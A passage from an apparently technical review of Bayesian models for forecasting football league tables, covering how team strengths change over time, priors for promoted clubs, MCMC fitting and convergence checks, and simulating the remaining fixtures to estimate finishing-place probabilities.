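$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2 \, \frac{\text{days}}{\tau}$$

Their best values for English football were τ = 100 and σ₀² = 1/37. These give a variance of about 0.002 over a week and 0.004 over a fortnight, close to Owen's range. Owen found that the two methods forecast about equally well with good priors. With poor priors, Owen's method did better because it could raise its variance until the strength estimates had adjusted.

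The continuous-time rule allows more change over a long gap, but treats 90 days of summer like 90 days of the season. Clubs sell players and change managers in the summer, so their strengths may well change more then. *A dynamic bivariate Poisson model for analysing and forecasting match results* (Koopman and Lit, 2015) adds variance at the summer break. This needs one more parameter, and the added variance is the same for every club, however many players it has replaced.

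Koopman and Lit's 2017 study is the broadest evidence that letting strengths change over time improves forecasts. After each match, their model raises a team's attack strength if it scored more than expected and lowers it if it scored less, roughly in proportion to the difference. They forecast nearly 15,000 matches in six European leagues over seven seasons. Changing strengths beat both static and down-weighted ones by a statistically significant margin in almost every comparison, except in the Dutch league, where the advantage was small.

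All these tests concern the next round, but a variance that works well for one week may not suit a whole season, because the changes in a random walk accumulate without limit. Over 38 rounds, a variance of 0.004 per round gives a standard deviation of 0.39, about the difference between Manchester United's attack and an average one in 1995/96. Even a variance of 0.001 gives about 0.2. Few clubs change that much in a year. Koopman and Lit's model can limit the drift by pulling each strength back towards the club's long-run mean, although the version without this pull gave the best forecasts in Spain.

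### A separate variance for every club and period

Macrì-Demartino and colleagues take the idea of variable change furthest. Their model divides each season into two halves and gives every club its own variance in each half, separately for attack and defence:

$$a_{i,t} \sim N\!\left(a_{i,t-1}, \frac{1}{\phi_{i,t}^2}\right)$$

$$\phi_{i,t} \sim p_i\, N^+(9,\, 1.5^2) + (1-p_i)\, N^+(0,\, 3^2)$$

Here N⁺ is a normal distribution cut off below zero, and a large φ means little change. The defensive weaknesses follow the same equations with their own values of φ. This is a spike-and-slab prior. In the first part, the spike, φ is about 9, so the standard deviation of the change is about 0.11. In the second part, the slab, φ is typically about 2 and the standard deviation about 0.5. A change of 0.5 multiplies a scoring rate by 1.65, so under the slab a club's previous strength has little influence.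 Each club has its own probability of the spike, *p*, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

The model discards a club's past only if its results in the current half-season differ from what its previous strength predicts by more than luck and ordinary drift can explain. An average attack scores about 25 goals in 19 matches. By a rough calculation, with even prior odds and a previous strength known exactly, the slab becomes more probable than the spike only if such a club scores about 16 goals or fewer, or 36 or more. Between those totals, the model keeps most of the information from earlier results. The change is gradual because the posterior weights the two possibilities by their probabilities.

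Girona finished third in Spain in 2023/24 and 16th a year later. The adaptive model's estimate of their attack peaked in the good season and then dropped sharply, while estimates from the models with a common variance changed more smoothly. Match forecasts were usually slightly better with the adaptive prior than with the older dynamic priors.

The model's advantage should be smaller in August. It can detect a change in a club's strength only after some of the new period's results are in, so at the start of 2024/25 it would have rated Girona as strong as a third-placed team. It would also have had little basis for choosing between the spike and the slab. Over ten half-seasons each club has 18 values of φ, nine for attack and nine for defence, and each is estimated mainly from a single half-season.

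### From one season to the next

Lau and Gandy use a much simpler rule that suits season forecasts directly. Their single strength per club, *x*, stays constant within a season and changes in the summer. For season *t*,

$$x_{i,t} \sim N\big(\eta\,(x_{i,t-1} - \bar{x}_{t-1}),\ \sigma_s^2\big) \quad \text{for clubs that stayed up}$$

$$x_{i,t} \sim N(\mu_p,\ \sigma_p^2) \quad \text{for promoted clubs}$$

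where the bar denotes the average strength of the clubs that stayed up. Lau and Gandy estimated the four parameters from Premier League results:

| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | Share of a club's strength carried over | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.05 |
| σₛ | Standard deviation of the yearly change | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| μₚ | Average strength of promoted clubs | −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.17 |
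| σₚ | Spread among promoted clubs | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.19 |

A carry-over of 0.97 means good clubs mostly stay good. Its range includes 1, so there may be no general movement towards the average. The yearly change of 0.08 affects both goals scored and conceded. It is worth about five points over a season, compared with about eight points for luck in individual results.

These estimates also suggest that the prior still matters at the end of a season. One season's results determine a club's strength with a standard error of about 0.10. By a rough calculation, a club that has been in the division for several years begins a season with an uncertainty of about 0.11, which combines past estimation error and the summer's change. Owen's best starting values in Scotland, 0.10 to 0.14 for each attack and defence, are similar.

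With an uncertainty of 0.11, the prior carries as much weight as a little over 30 matches. After ten matches it still accounts for about three-quarters of the estimate, and the new results do not outweigh it until spring. They would count for more if strengths also changed during the season, but a bad prior would still make forecasts less accurate well after August.

### Promoted clubs

Suppose a promoted club with a strength of −0.24 plays at home to a club of average strength. It is expected to score 1.446 × e^(−0.24), or 1.14 goals, and its opponent 1.031 × e^(0.24), or 1.31, so the promoted club is not the favourite even at home. The table shows the same match for promoted clubs one standard deviation below and above the promoted-club average of −0.24, and for a club of average strength. The last column gives expected points over 38 matches if every opponent were average.

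| Strength | Goals for and against at home | Win, draw, defeat at home (%) | Points in a season |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.36 | 1.01, 1.48 | 26, 26, 48 | 30 |
| −0.24 | 1.14, 1.31 | 32, 27, 41 | 37 |
| −0.12 | 1.28, 1.16 | 39, 27, 34 | 44 |
| 0 | 1.45, 1.03 | 47, 26, 27 | 52 |

In this model, promoted clubs differ from established clubs mainly in their lower expected strength. The uncertainty about that strength is almost the same, at 0.12 for promoted clubs and 0.11 for established ones. Only about one promoted club in 40 would be better than the average of the clubs that stayed up.

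Other forecasters have used cruder starting values. Owen gave the promoted club the strengths of the club it replaced, so it at least starts out weak, but he called the method simplistic. Koopman and Lit considered setting a new club's strengths to zero, halfway between a top club and a poor one, because little is known about it. By Lau and Gandy's estimates, this would overrate a typical promoted club by about 15 points a season. Koopman and Lit's alternative chooses the new clubs' strengths so that the league average stays the same as before the relegated clubs left. They worried that this makes new clubs too weak, but it looks like the safer assumption in England.

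Lau and Gandy's prior is also limited because it is the same for every promoted club. It does not account for a club's earlier Premier League seasons or how the club won promotion. A club that returns after one year therefore starts level with one that has never been there, and a second-tier champion with 100 points receives the same forecast as a play-off winner with 70 until they start playing.

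A model that covers several divisions can use a promoted club's results in the lower division to estimate its strength. In *Dynamic modelling and prediction of English football league matches for betting*, Crowder, Dixon and colleagues (2002) modelled all 92 English league clubs this way, letting their strengths change over time from 1992 to 1997. Putting the divisions on one scale is difficult because clubs in different divisions do not meet in the league. The comparison has to rely on clubs that move up or down, and on cup matches if the data include them.

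*Tracking Football Team Strengths with a Bayesian Kalman Model*, published on a personal website, also covers several divisions. Each club's strength drifts towards the mean of its current division, with 77 per cent of the gap remaining after a year. A promoted club's strength therefore rises gradually even if its results only match expectations, which might be a fair allowance for the better players it can afford in a richer division.

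### What results alone miss

Every method so far detects a change in a club's strength only through its effect on scores. If a club sells its best striker in July, the model keeps the old attack strength in August and lowers it over the following months. New managers raise the same problem. Injuries differ because they are temporary. Losing a striker for six weeks should lower the attack strength for six weeks, but a random walk does not use the return date, so its best guess for the rest of the season is the lower level.

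One solution is to add outside information as a covariate, meaning a measured quantity that helps to predict strength. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues suggest squad market values, recent injuries and match statistics such as shots, though their own model uses only results. A squad's value could enter through the mean of the prior:

$$a_i \sim N(m + \beta v_i,\ s^2)$$

Here *v* is the logarithm of the squad's value relative to the league average, and β is estimated from past seasons. The squad's value sets the initial estimate of the club's strength, which results then update as usual. This should help most with promoted clubs and clubs that have bought or sold heavily. It should help less with settled clubs, because last season's results already contain much of the same information.

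Betting odds are a more general covariate, since bookmakers and their customers take account of transfers, injuries and managers. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* models each scoring rate as a weighted average of a rate estimated from past results and one derived from the odds. If a promoted club's rate were 1.14 goals from past results and 1.30 from the odds, equal weights would give 1.22.

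Bookmakers offer odds on individual matches only shortly before they take place, so a forecaster predicting the season in August would have to use outright odds, such as those on the title or relegation, and find strengths that reproduce them. A forecast built this way also can't show that the goal model adds information beyond the betting odds, because the odds are already an input.

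## Fitting the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bayesian updating is simple arithmetic when there is a single unknown scoring rate. Ridall and colleagues describe the rate with a gamma distribution with parameters *p* and *q* and mean *p*/*q*. After a match, they get the posterior by adding the team's goals to *p* and 1 to *q*. If *p* is 15 and *q* is 10, the expected rate is 1.5 goals. If the team then scores three, the parameters become 18 and 11 and the expected rate rises to 1.64.

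No such shortcut exists for a whole league, because each scoring rate combines several unknowns: a club's attack strength, its opponent's defensive weakness and the home advantage. Three goals are better evidence of a strong attack if the opponent defends well. The model estimates the opponent's defence from its matches against other clubs, but the goals it concedes in those matches also depend on how well the other clubs attack. The model therefore has to estimate all the clubs' strengths together.

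The posterior has no closed form, so no formula gives its mean or range directly. A static model of 20 clubs has 40 free parameters: 38 for attack and defence, the intercept and the home advantage. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is easy for any one set of values, but turning the product into a probability requires its total over all possible sets. Trying only ten values of each parameter would mean 10⁴⁰ combinations. Lau and Gandy use one strength per club per season, so with seven seasons of results and six shared parameters, their model has 146 unknowns.

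### A Metropolis–Hastings step

MCMC does not need this total. As Nolan and colleagues explain, its algorithms typically use only the ratio of the posterior at two sets of values, and the total cancels. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Lau and Gandy use, starts from some set of values and repeats the same step many times:

1. Propose a new set by making a small random change to the current one.
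2. Divide the posterior density of the new set by that of the current set.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new set. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and record the current set again.

Suppose the prior is flat and the proposal changes only one club's attack strength, by δ. If the club has scored *G* goals and the current values predict Λ, the ratio is

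$$r = \exp\left[\delta G - \Lambda\,(e^{\delta} - 1)\right]$$

If a club with a scoring rate of 1.5 scored three goals in its only match, raising its attack strength by 0.1 would raise the rate to 1.66 and give a ratio of exp(0.3 − 1.5(e^0.1 − 1)), or about 1.15. The higher rate fits the result better, so the algorithm would accept the move. A later proposal to return to 1.5 would have a ratio of 1/1.15, or 0.87. The algorithm would draw a random number between 0 and 1 and accept the move if the number was below 0.87.

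Because the chain accepts some moves to less probable values, it samples the whole posterior instead of only climbing to the peak. If it moved only between these two rates, it would accept every proposal to move to the more probable rate and 87 per cent of proposals to move back. Over a long run, the moves in each direction must balance, so the chain would spend 1.15 times as long at the more probable rate, matching the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. This assumes that a proposal and its reverse are equally likely. If they are not, the ratio used to accept or reject moves needs a correction factor.

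The size of the proposed change matters a lot. Suppose a club has scored 57 goals in 38 matches, exactly as its current values predict. A proposal to raise its attack strength by 0.1 has a ratio of 0.74, so the chain usually accepts it. For a rise of 0.5, the ratio is about 1 in 5,000. The chain nearly always rejects large changes. It accepts tiny ones, but takes a very long time to cover the plausible range with them.

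### Moving the strengths in blocks

Lau and Gandy change the parameters in groups. In 80 per cent of steps they pick a season at random and add a separate random change, with a standard deviation of 0.014, to the strength of every club in it. In the other 20 per cent they change one group of shared parameters, chosen with equal probability from the home scoring rate, the away scoring rate, the two parameters for summer changes and the two for promoted clubs. This concentrates the computing effort on the strengths, which are most of the unknowns.

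One season's results leave a club's strength uncertain by up to about 0.1, which is seven times the size of a typical step in the chain. A random walk needs around 50 steps to move that far, and with seven seasons of data, only one step in nine changes the strengths for any given season. Consecutive states of the chain are therefore very similar.

After each change in the data, Lau and Gandy discard the first 10,000 steps, called the burn-in, because the chain may start at improbable values. They then keep every 80th state as a posterior draw. In a trial run, draws at this spacing were still correlated enough to double the variance of the estimates, so two stored draws are worth about one independent draw. Keeping more states would add a little information but would mean simulating a season for each extra draw.

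### Hamiltonian sampling

Nolan and colleagues and Macrì-Demartino and colleagues fitted their 2026 football models in Stan, a program that takes a written description of a model and samples its posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This more efficient sampler uses the slope of the log posterior. With a flat prior, the slope for a club's attack strength is the number of goals it has scored minus the number the current parameter values predict. If a club has scored 70 and the values predict 60, the slope is 10, so a stronger attack would fit better.

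The sampler gives the current values a random push and calculates the path they would follow, like a ball rolling over a surface whose lowest points are the most probable values. The path can end far from its start, at values the sampler is still likely to accept. Each iteration requires calculating the surface's slope many times, but consecutive draws can be almost independent.

Macrì-Demartino and colleagues ran four separate chains of 4,000 iterations and discarded the first half of each, which left 8,000 draws. With Lau and Gandy's spacing between draws, 8,000 draws would take 640,000 steps, though each of those steps takes much less computation.

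### Checking convergence

Modellers run several chains from different starting points because a single chain can look settled while missing part of the posterior. The usual measure of whether the chains agree is

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{W}}$$

where *W* is the average variance within the chains and *V* is an estimate of the total variance, including differences between chains. If the chains agree, the result is close to 1. Suppose an attack strength has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of four chains, but one chain's average is 0.1 higher than the others. R̂ is then about 1.12. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues set a limit of 1.01, and all their models met it.

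Even when the chains agree, there may be too few draws for precise estimates. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the correlated ones. The "bulk" version measures this for the centre of the distribution, and the "tail" version for the extremes, which determine a 95 per cent range. In an independent Poisson model of the Premier League, the attack strengths had an average bulk size of 2,321 and a tail size of 3,405 from the 8,000 draws.

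The lowest average bulk effective sample size for any of the paper's models was 441, not far above the recommended minimum of 400. That is still ample for estimating a club's average strength. If the strength has a standard deviation of 0.1, 441 independent draws give its mean a standard error of 0.005, equivalent to about 0.2 points over a season.

Sampling is harder when strengths change between seasons, because each season's value depends on its neighbours. In *Modeling Match Results in Soccer using a Hierarchical Bayesian Poisson Model*, Bååth fitted five seasons of La Liga using JAGS, an older program for Bayesian models. With one fixed strength per club, the run took a couple of minutes. When Bååth let strengths change each season, the draws became much more correlated, and a run four times as long produced the same number of stored draws, 15,000.

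Passing these checks means that the samples represent the model's posterior, not that the model is right. *What If They Took the Shot?* (2025), which fits a model of football shots with a Hamiltonian sampler, makes this distinction explicitly. Running the chains for longer will not correct an independent Poisson model that predicts too few drawn matches.

### Updating after new results

A new round of matches changes the posterior only slightly, so most of the old draws are still useful. Lau and Gandy store them in a database with a weight of 1 each. When results arrive, they multiply each draw's weight by the probability of those results given the team strengths in that draw. If a club scores three goals, the weight of a draw that gave it a scoring rate of 1.66 rises by 15 per cent relative to one that gave it 1.5, as in the Metropolis–Hastings example. The probability that a club finishes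 in a given place is then the weighted share of simulated seasons in which it finishes there.

Repeated reweighting concentrates the weight on fewer and fewer draws. Lau and Gandy track this with a version of the effective sample size for weights *w*:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The formula gives 10,000 for ten thousand equal weights, and 5,000 if half of them fall to zero and the rest stay equal. When the weights become too uneven, the system deletes the oldest draws.

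The chain resumes from its last position when the estimated standard error of any of the 400 rank probabilities exceeds 0.0125, and pauses when all the standard errors are below 0.01. The gap between these thresholds keeps the chain from switching on and off after every match. A new season starts with no results for reweighting the draws, so each draw gets new strengths sampled from the model's priors for summer changes and promoted clubs.

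Lau and Gandy ran the system over two Premier League seasons, adding the 760 results one at a time, in 7-day batches and in 30-day batches:

| | Single match | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches | 760 | 70 | 20 |
| Matches per batch | 1 | 3 to 21 | 10 to 53 |
| Times sampling resumed | 39 | 31 | 18 |
| MCMC steps (millions) | 24.01 | 14.23 | 9.24 |
| Average share of new draws after a batch (%) | 2 | 20 | 53.6 |

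Sampling resumed after 5 per cent of single matches, 44 per cent of weekly batches and 90 per cent of monthly ones. By a rough calculation, a fresh fit needs about 5,000 stored draws to reach a standard error of 0.01, which takes 410,000 steps including the burn-in. Refitting after every batch would then take 312 million steps for single matches, 29 million for weekly batches and 8 million for monthly ones. Compared with refitting, reusing draws saves over 90 per cent of the work for single matches, about half for weekly batches and nothing for monthly ones.

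The three runs produced nearly the same forecasts for 2012/13. Manchester United's chance of winning the title was 46, 47 and 47 per cent, and Manchester City's was 32, 29 and 29 per cent. These differences are consistent with the error the system allows.

Lau and Gandy also tested the system on simulated data from a simpler model whose exact posterior they could calculate. Over 100 runs, the estimated bias in the two strengths they report was at most 0.005. It was largest at a point where 81 of the runs were using only reweighted draws.

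Their effective sample size measures only how even the weights are, so it can't detect a faulty chain. If a chain stored the same values 10,000 times, the formula would still give 10,000, and the estimated error would be zero. The system therefore still needs a sampler that moves properly through the posterior.

### What MCMC adds to maximum likelihood

A plug-in forecast uses only the maximum likelihood estimates and leaves out the uncertainty about them. MCMC also samples other plausible sets of values, which show how the parameters vary together. The uncertainty can be large for shared parameters such as the spread among promoted clubs, where the upper end of Lau and Gandy's 95 per cent range is at least three times the lower end.

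A forecaster can sometimes account for parameter uncertainty without MCMC. After a full season, the posterior of a static model is close to normal, so normal draws around the maximum likelihood estimates would represent the uncertainty fairly well. The approximation is worse early in the season, for variance parameters estimated from little data, and for priors such as the spike-and-slab mixture.

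A Bayesian model can improve match forecasts without MCMC. In tests on 20 Premier League seasons, Ridall and colleagues found that a Bayesian Poisson model gave better within-season forecasts than models fitted by maximum likelihood. They fitted the Bayesian model with a fast approximation rather than MCMC, so the improvement presumably came mostly from the prior.

### Faster alternatives

Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) replaces MCMC's long random walk with a series of normal approximations. It finds the peak of the posterior by numerical optimisation, then averages over plausible values of the few parameters that control the priors, such as the spread of attack strengths. In *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches*, Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) used INLA to fit a hierarchical Poisson model to leagues around the world, and took 1,000 draws from the approximate posterior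 to forecast each match. A season simulation could use such draws just as it uses MCMC draws. INLA suits models with normally distributed strengths and few variance parameters, but not one with a separate variance for every club and half-season.

A Kalman filter suits frequent updates better, because it revises the current estimates after each match without returning to the old results. It is exact only when the strengths and observations follow linear, normal models, which goals do not, so football versions have to approximate. Ridall and colleagues built a similar filter from the gamma arithmetic described above, fixing the other unknowns at their latest estimates in each update. Estimating the filter's fixed settings from 18 seasons took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and updating it after each later match takes only a few simple calculations. By their account, Crowder and colleagues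 began with MCMC for their model of the English divisions but switched to an approximation because of the computing time.

Particle filters, also called sequential Monte Carlo, represent each club's strength by a large set of random values. After a match, the filter reweights these values by the likelihood of the score and resamples them, which removes most of the improbable ones. This avoids the normal approximation but adds random error, and the computation grows with the number of values. The choice of filter may matter little. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) tested three filters with a bivariate Poisson model on a Premier League season. Their average log-loss, a measure of forecast error, was between 0.950 and 0.954, compared with 0.961 to 0.965 for filters that used only wins, draws and defeats.

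The filters of Duffield and colleagues reduce computation by treating the clubs' strengths as independent after each update, although a match makes the two clubs' estimates depend on each other. This probably does little harm in a league, since any two clubs meet in only two of their 38 matches. The filters also use single estimates of settings such as the speed at which strengths change, so they leave out the uncertainty about those settings.

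Lau and Gandy recommend trying ordinary MCMC before particle methods, which take more computing time in their setting and require more choices, such as the number of particles. MCMC is fast enough for weekly forecasts of one league, even if a run takes an hour. Replaying 20 past seasons round by round would require 760 fits, and a filter or INLA can then save days of computing.

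## Simulating the remaining fixtures

To turn posterior draws into finishing places, a program simulates the remaining fixtures once with each draw. The main decision is which quantities to sample anew for every match and which to hold fixed for a whole simulated season.

### The algorithm

The program starts with the current table, including any points deductions, and a list of the unplayed matches. It then repeats these steps:

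1. Take one posterior draw, which contains every club's attack strength and defensive weakness, the intercept and the home advantage.
2. Compute both teams' scoring rates for every unplayed match.
3. Draw each team's goals at random from the Poisson distribution with that rate.
4. Add the points and goals to the current table.
5. Rank the clubs, using the league's own rules to separate those level on points.
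6. Record every club's place and points total.
7. Return to step 1 with the next posterior draw.

After *N* simulated seasons, the estimated probability that club *i* finishes in place *r* is the share of seasons in which it did:

$$\hat{P}(R_i = r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_i^{(n)} = r\}$$

Here $R_i^{(n)}$ is the club's place in season *n*, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

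Step 3 needs only one random number between 0 and 1 for each team. Suppose Manchester United are at home to Arsenal, and an MCMC draw gives United a scoring rate of 1.44 and Arsenal a rate of 0.76, as in Lee's estimates for 1995/96. United score at most one goal with probability 0.578 and at most two with probability 0.824. A random number of 0.62 falls between these, so United score twice. A second number of 0.30 is below 0.468, the probability that Arsenal fail to score, so the match ends 2–0. If the model makes the two scores dependent, as the Dixon–Coles correction does, the program has to draw both teams' goals together from the grid of scores.

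Points deductions need no modelling once a league has imposed them. The website *League Table Predictor* includes them in the starting table but does not guess at future ones, according to *How to Calculate League Position Probabilities*, which explains the site's method. A forecaster who knows of a pending case could simulate the season with and without the deduction and weight the two forecasts by the chance of each ruling.

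### One draw for all of a club's matches

Each simulated season uses a single posterior draw because an error about a club's strength affects all its remaining matches together. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose luck gives a club's points from one match a standard deviation of 1.32, roughly what an even contest produces. Suppose also that the forecaster is unsure of the club's strength by 0.15 points per match. Over *n* matches, the standard deviation of the club's points is

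$$\sqrt{1.32^2\, n + 0.15^2\, n^2}$$

Luck in one match is independent of luck in the next, so its total variance over *n* matches grows with *n*. The error in a team's estimated strength is the same in every match, so its total grows with *n* and the variance of that total with *n*². If a program drew a new strength for each match, these errors would also be independent, and their total variance would grow only with *n*. The table gives the standard deviation in points under each approach.

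| Matches left | Strength treated as known | One draw per season | New draw for each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 4.44 | 4.20 |
| 19 | 5.75 | 6.42 | 5.79 |
| 38 | 8.14 | 9.93 | 8.19 |

Uncertainty about team strength hardly matters with five matches left, but over a whole season it accounts for a third of the variance in a team's simulated points total, raising the standard deviation from 8.1 points to 9.9. Redrawing the strengths for each match, instead of once per simulated season, gives a standard deviation of only 8.2 points, even though the draws come from the correct posterior.

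Treating club strengths as known, instead of drawing them from the posterior once per simulated season, changes the probabilities of unlikely outcomes most. For example, if clubs with fewer than 36 points are relegated, a club with 52 expected points has a 2.5 per cent chance of relegation when the forecaster treats its strength as known and a 5.4 per cent chance when the forecaster draws it once per season. Both figures use a normal approximation.

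Checking match forecasts won't detect this mistake. A program that redraws the strengths for every match still gives each match the right probabilities, because it averages over the same posterior. But it treats a club's matches as independent, which distorts the forecasts of points totals and league positions. A model could therefore do very well against bookmakers' match odds and still give season forecasts that are too confident.

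### Plug-in forecasts

*Making Predictions*, a worked example of a Bayesian goal model for European leagues, simulates the rest of the season once at every stored iteration of the chain, as Lau and Gandy do. It rejects the plug-in approach, which computes one scoring rate for each team in each match from the posterior means.

Plug-in forecasts remain common. *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* (2026) simulates the European club competitions with Elo ratings, which rise after good results and fall after bad ones. It fixes the ratings at the start of the season and describes this as the usual approach. Pitcan simulated the last 12 rounds of the 2025/26 Serie A season 20,000 times from one set of estimates.

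A plug-in forecast ignores uncertainty in the estimated team strengths, and how much this matters depends mainly on how many matches remain. When Van Eetvelde and colleagues simulated the rest of the 2019/20 Ligue 1 season, each club had ten or eleven matches left. They estimated the strengths from that season alone, which leaves more uncertainty than using several years of data. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that including this uncertainty would have widened the spread of each club's points by only about a tenth. Marseille's 77 per cent chance of second place would probably have been a little lower. The same method would greatly understate the uncertainty in September, when only a few matches have been played and more than 30 remain.

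A program should redraw anything that varies from one match to the next, such as which players are available. The rival player-based model that Van Eetvelde and colleagues tested gives every player a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable for any given match, then picks the best line-up from the rest. These absences are independent, so they mostly average out over a season. Real injuries often last for weeks, so a more realistic simulation would keep an injured player out for several matches in a row.

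### Should strengths change during the simulated season?

Lau and Gandy's model keeps strengths constant within a season, so the simulation holds them fixed too. A dynamic model estimates how much a club's strength changes from round to round, and a simulation that freezes the strengths at today's values leaves those changes out. To include them, the program draws the current strengths and then adds a random change before each simulated round. The filter of Ridall and colleagues has a "forgetting" parameter for this purpose. The filter discards a little information at each step ahead, so a club's strength in May is less certain than its strength next week.

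The spread of the forecast points totals depends heavily on how much team strengths change between rounds. Owen estimated a random-walk variance of about 0.001 per round from the Scottish results. By a rough calculation, if attack and defence each vary this much, the changes add a standard deviation of 5.7 points to a 38-match total, as much as the uncertainty about the starting strength in the example above. The overall standard deviation would rise from 9.9 points to 11.4. With a variance of 0.004, the top of the range that gave Owen's best forecasts of the next round in 2003/04, it would be about 15. A club with 52 expected points would then have a 95 per cent range from about 22 to 82, which is hard to believe for an ordinary mid-table side.

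*Tracking Football Team Strengths with a Bayesian Kalman Model* describes ratings that move between matches, with a variance of 0.0017 per week and a slow pull towards the division's average. Over 38 weeks this gives a standard deviation of 0.23, about a fifth of the assumed gap between average clubs in the top two divisions. The league table forecasts use the same ratings but, inconsistently, hold strengths fixed within each simulated season. This appears to do little harm, since 81 per cent of actual points totals in past seasons fell within the 80 per cent ranges forecast at the start of the season. The uncertainty about starting strengths may be wide enough to cover some of the later change.

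FiveThirtyEight, an American website known for its election forecasts, instead updated its ratings using the results of the simulated matches, which widened the range of possible outcomes (Clement Lee, *FiveThirtyEight’s club football predictions*, 2023). *fivethirtyeight publishes its sports forecasting formulae*, describing the site's ice hockey forecasts, reports that the site called this running a simulation "hot".

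Updating a club's estimated strength after each simulated match is a legitimate way to represent uncertainty about that strength, even though a simulated win is only a random number and cannot make the club better. Suppose a club's scoring rate has the gamma distribution used earlier, with a mean of 1.5 goals and a variance of 0.15. One program draws a rate and uses it for two matches. Another simulates the first match, updates the distribution with the simulated score, and then simulates the second. Both programs give every pair of scores the same probability, so the covariance between the goals in the two matches is 0.15 in both.

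The equivalence is exact only if the program updates the full distribution by Bayes' rule and draws from it each time. Elo-type ratings change after each result by an amount that forecasters tune on real matches. That amount has to allow for both early uncertainty about a club's strength and real changes in it, so simulating with these ratings includes both sources of uncertainty, but only approximately. In Koopman and Lit's 2017 model, strengths change only in response to results, so the simulation has to update them after each simulated result. Drawing an uncertain strength and then also changing it after every simulated result would count the same uncertainty twice.

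For a full-season forecast, it seems safest to use one posterior draw of the team strengths for each simulated season, then either keep those strengths fixed or move them slightly back towards a long-run level as the season progresses.

### Checking the program on a final day

Errors in a simulation program are easy to miss because the output is random and usually looks plausible, so it helps to test the program on a case with a known answer. Suppose only two clubs can win the title on the last day. Club A has 80 points and wins its match with probability 0.5. Club B has 78 points and a better goal difference, and wins its match with probability 0.6. The two matches are independent.

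B has to win, because a draw would leave it on 79 points and A already has 80. A win would take B to 81, while A would finish on 83 with a win, 81 with a draw or 80 with a defeat. B has the better goal difference, so it takes the title if it wins and A does not. The probability of this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The value of a wrong answer can help identify the error in the program. If A draws with probability 0.25 and loses with probability 0.25, a program that always ranks A above B when they are level on points would put B's chance at 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, while one that separates them at random would put it at 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225.

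*League Table Predictor* orders tied clubs at random by design, because it does not simulate goals. In this example, B would lose a quarter of its title chance, and running more simulations would not correct this. Late in the season, such a program could break ties by current goal difference, because a few matches seldom overturn a large gap. In August there is no gap, but ties between any two particular clubs are also rarer then.

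Even when a program simulates goals, it can rank tied clubs incorrectly if it applies the wrong tiebreak rule. Pitcan ranks Serie A clubs level on points by goal difference and then goals scored, although the league uses head-to-head results first. In Pitcan's simulations, exact ties affecting relegation occurred less than 0.01 per cent of the time. These were presumably ties on points, goal difference and goals scored, because ties on points alone are much more common. By a rough calculation, two clubs with equal expected totals and 12 matches left finish level on points about 6 per cent of the time. Every simulated season included full scores, so the program could have applied the head-to-head rule.

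If a league is small enough, exact calculation can replace simulation. Pitcan enumerated all 59,049 outcomes of a reduced four-club league (ten matches with three possible results each) to confirm that, when matches are independent, selecting the seasons in which a match had a given result is equivalent to fixing that result in advance. Complete enumeration is feasible only for very small cases, since the number of outcomes for 380 matches has 182 digits.

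### Simulation error

Even a correct program will not return exactly 0.30. With *N* independent simulated seasons, the standard error of an estimated probability *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For *p* = 0.30 and 10,000 seasons, the standard error is 0.0046, so B's estimated chance would fall between 29.1 and 30.9 per cent in about 95 per cent of runs. Lee's 1,000 simulated seasons would give a standard error of 0.014, and the 100,000 that Van Eetvelde and colleagues used would give 0.0014. Halving the error takes four times as many seasons.

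Published forecasts often show more digits than the number of simulations supports. Sky's 10,000 simulations gave Nottingham Forest and Coventry the same 43.1 per cent chance of relegation. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a second run would probably give the two clubs different figures.

Estimating a club's average rank takes fewer simulated seasons than estimating a small probability. *Leicester's Tale* (2026) simulated the 2015/16 Premier League 1,000 times from the quality of the clubs' scoring chances. Most clubs' simulated ranks changed little after 500 seasons, and those of mid-table clubs settled by 750 to 1,000. That is enough for an average rank, but an outcome with a true probability of 1 per cent would occur only about ten times in 1,000 seasons, with a standard deviation of about three.

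The formula assumes independent seasons, but consecutive MCMC draws are correlated. Lau and Gandy therefore estimate the error by dividing their stored draws into consecutive batches and measuring how much each rank probability varies between batches. They try batches of 10 and 50 draws, use the larger of the two estimated errors, and replenish the draws if there are fewer than 20 batches. Their upper limit for the standard error is 0.0125, which is the standard error that about 1,600 independent seasons would give for a probability near one half.

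If posterior draws are slow to compute, a program can simulate several seasons from each. In the 38-match example, simulating ten seasons per draw instead of one would cut the variance of a club's average simulated points by about 60 per cent. Ten thousand seasons from 1,000 draws still give a less precise average than 10,000 seasons from separate draws, because seasons that share a draw also share its error about the strengths. Once each draw has many seasons, adding more barely reduces the variance, and only more posterior draws help.

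Simulation error is usually the smallest error in the forecast. If A's true chance of winning on the final day is 0.45 rather than 0.50, B's title chance is 0.33. That change in B's chance is more than six times the standard error from simulating 10,000 seasons, and simulating a million would not reveal it.

### Expected points, likely places and joint events

Two clubs with almost the same expected points can have quite different chances of winning the title. Near the end of the 2016/17 La Liga season, *Making Predictions* gave Barcelona 87.9 expected points and a 65.6 per cent chance of the title, and Real Madrid 87.6 points and a 34.4 per cent chance. The 0.3-point gap can't explain this difference alone. With few matches left, the clubs would often finish level on points, and presumably Barcelona won most of those ties.

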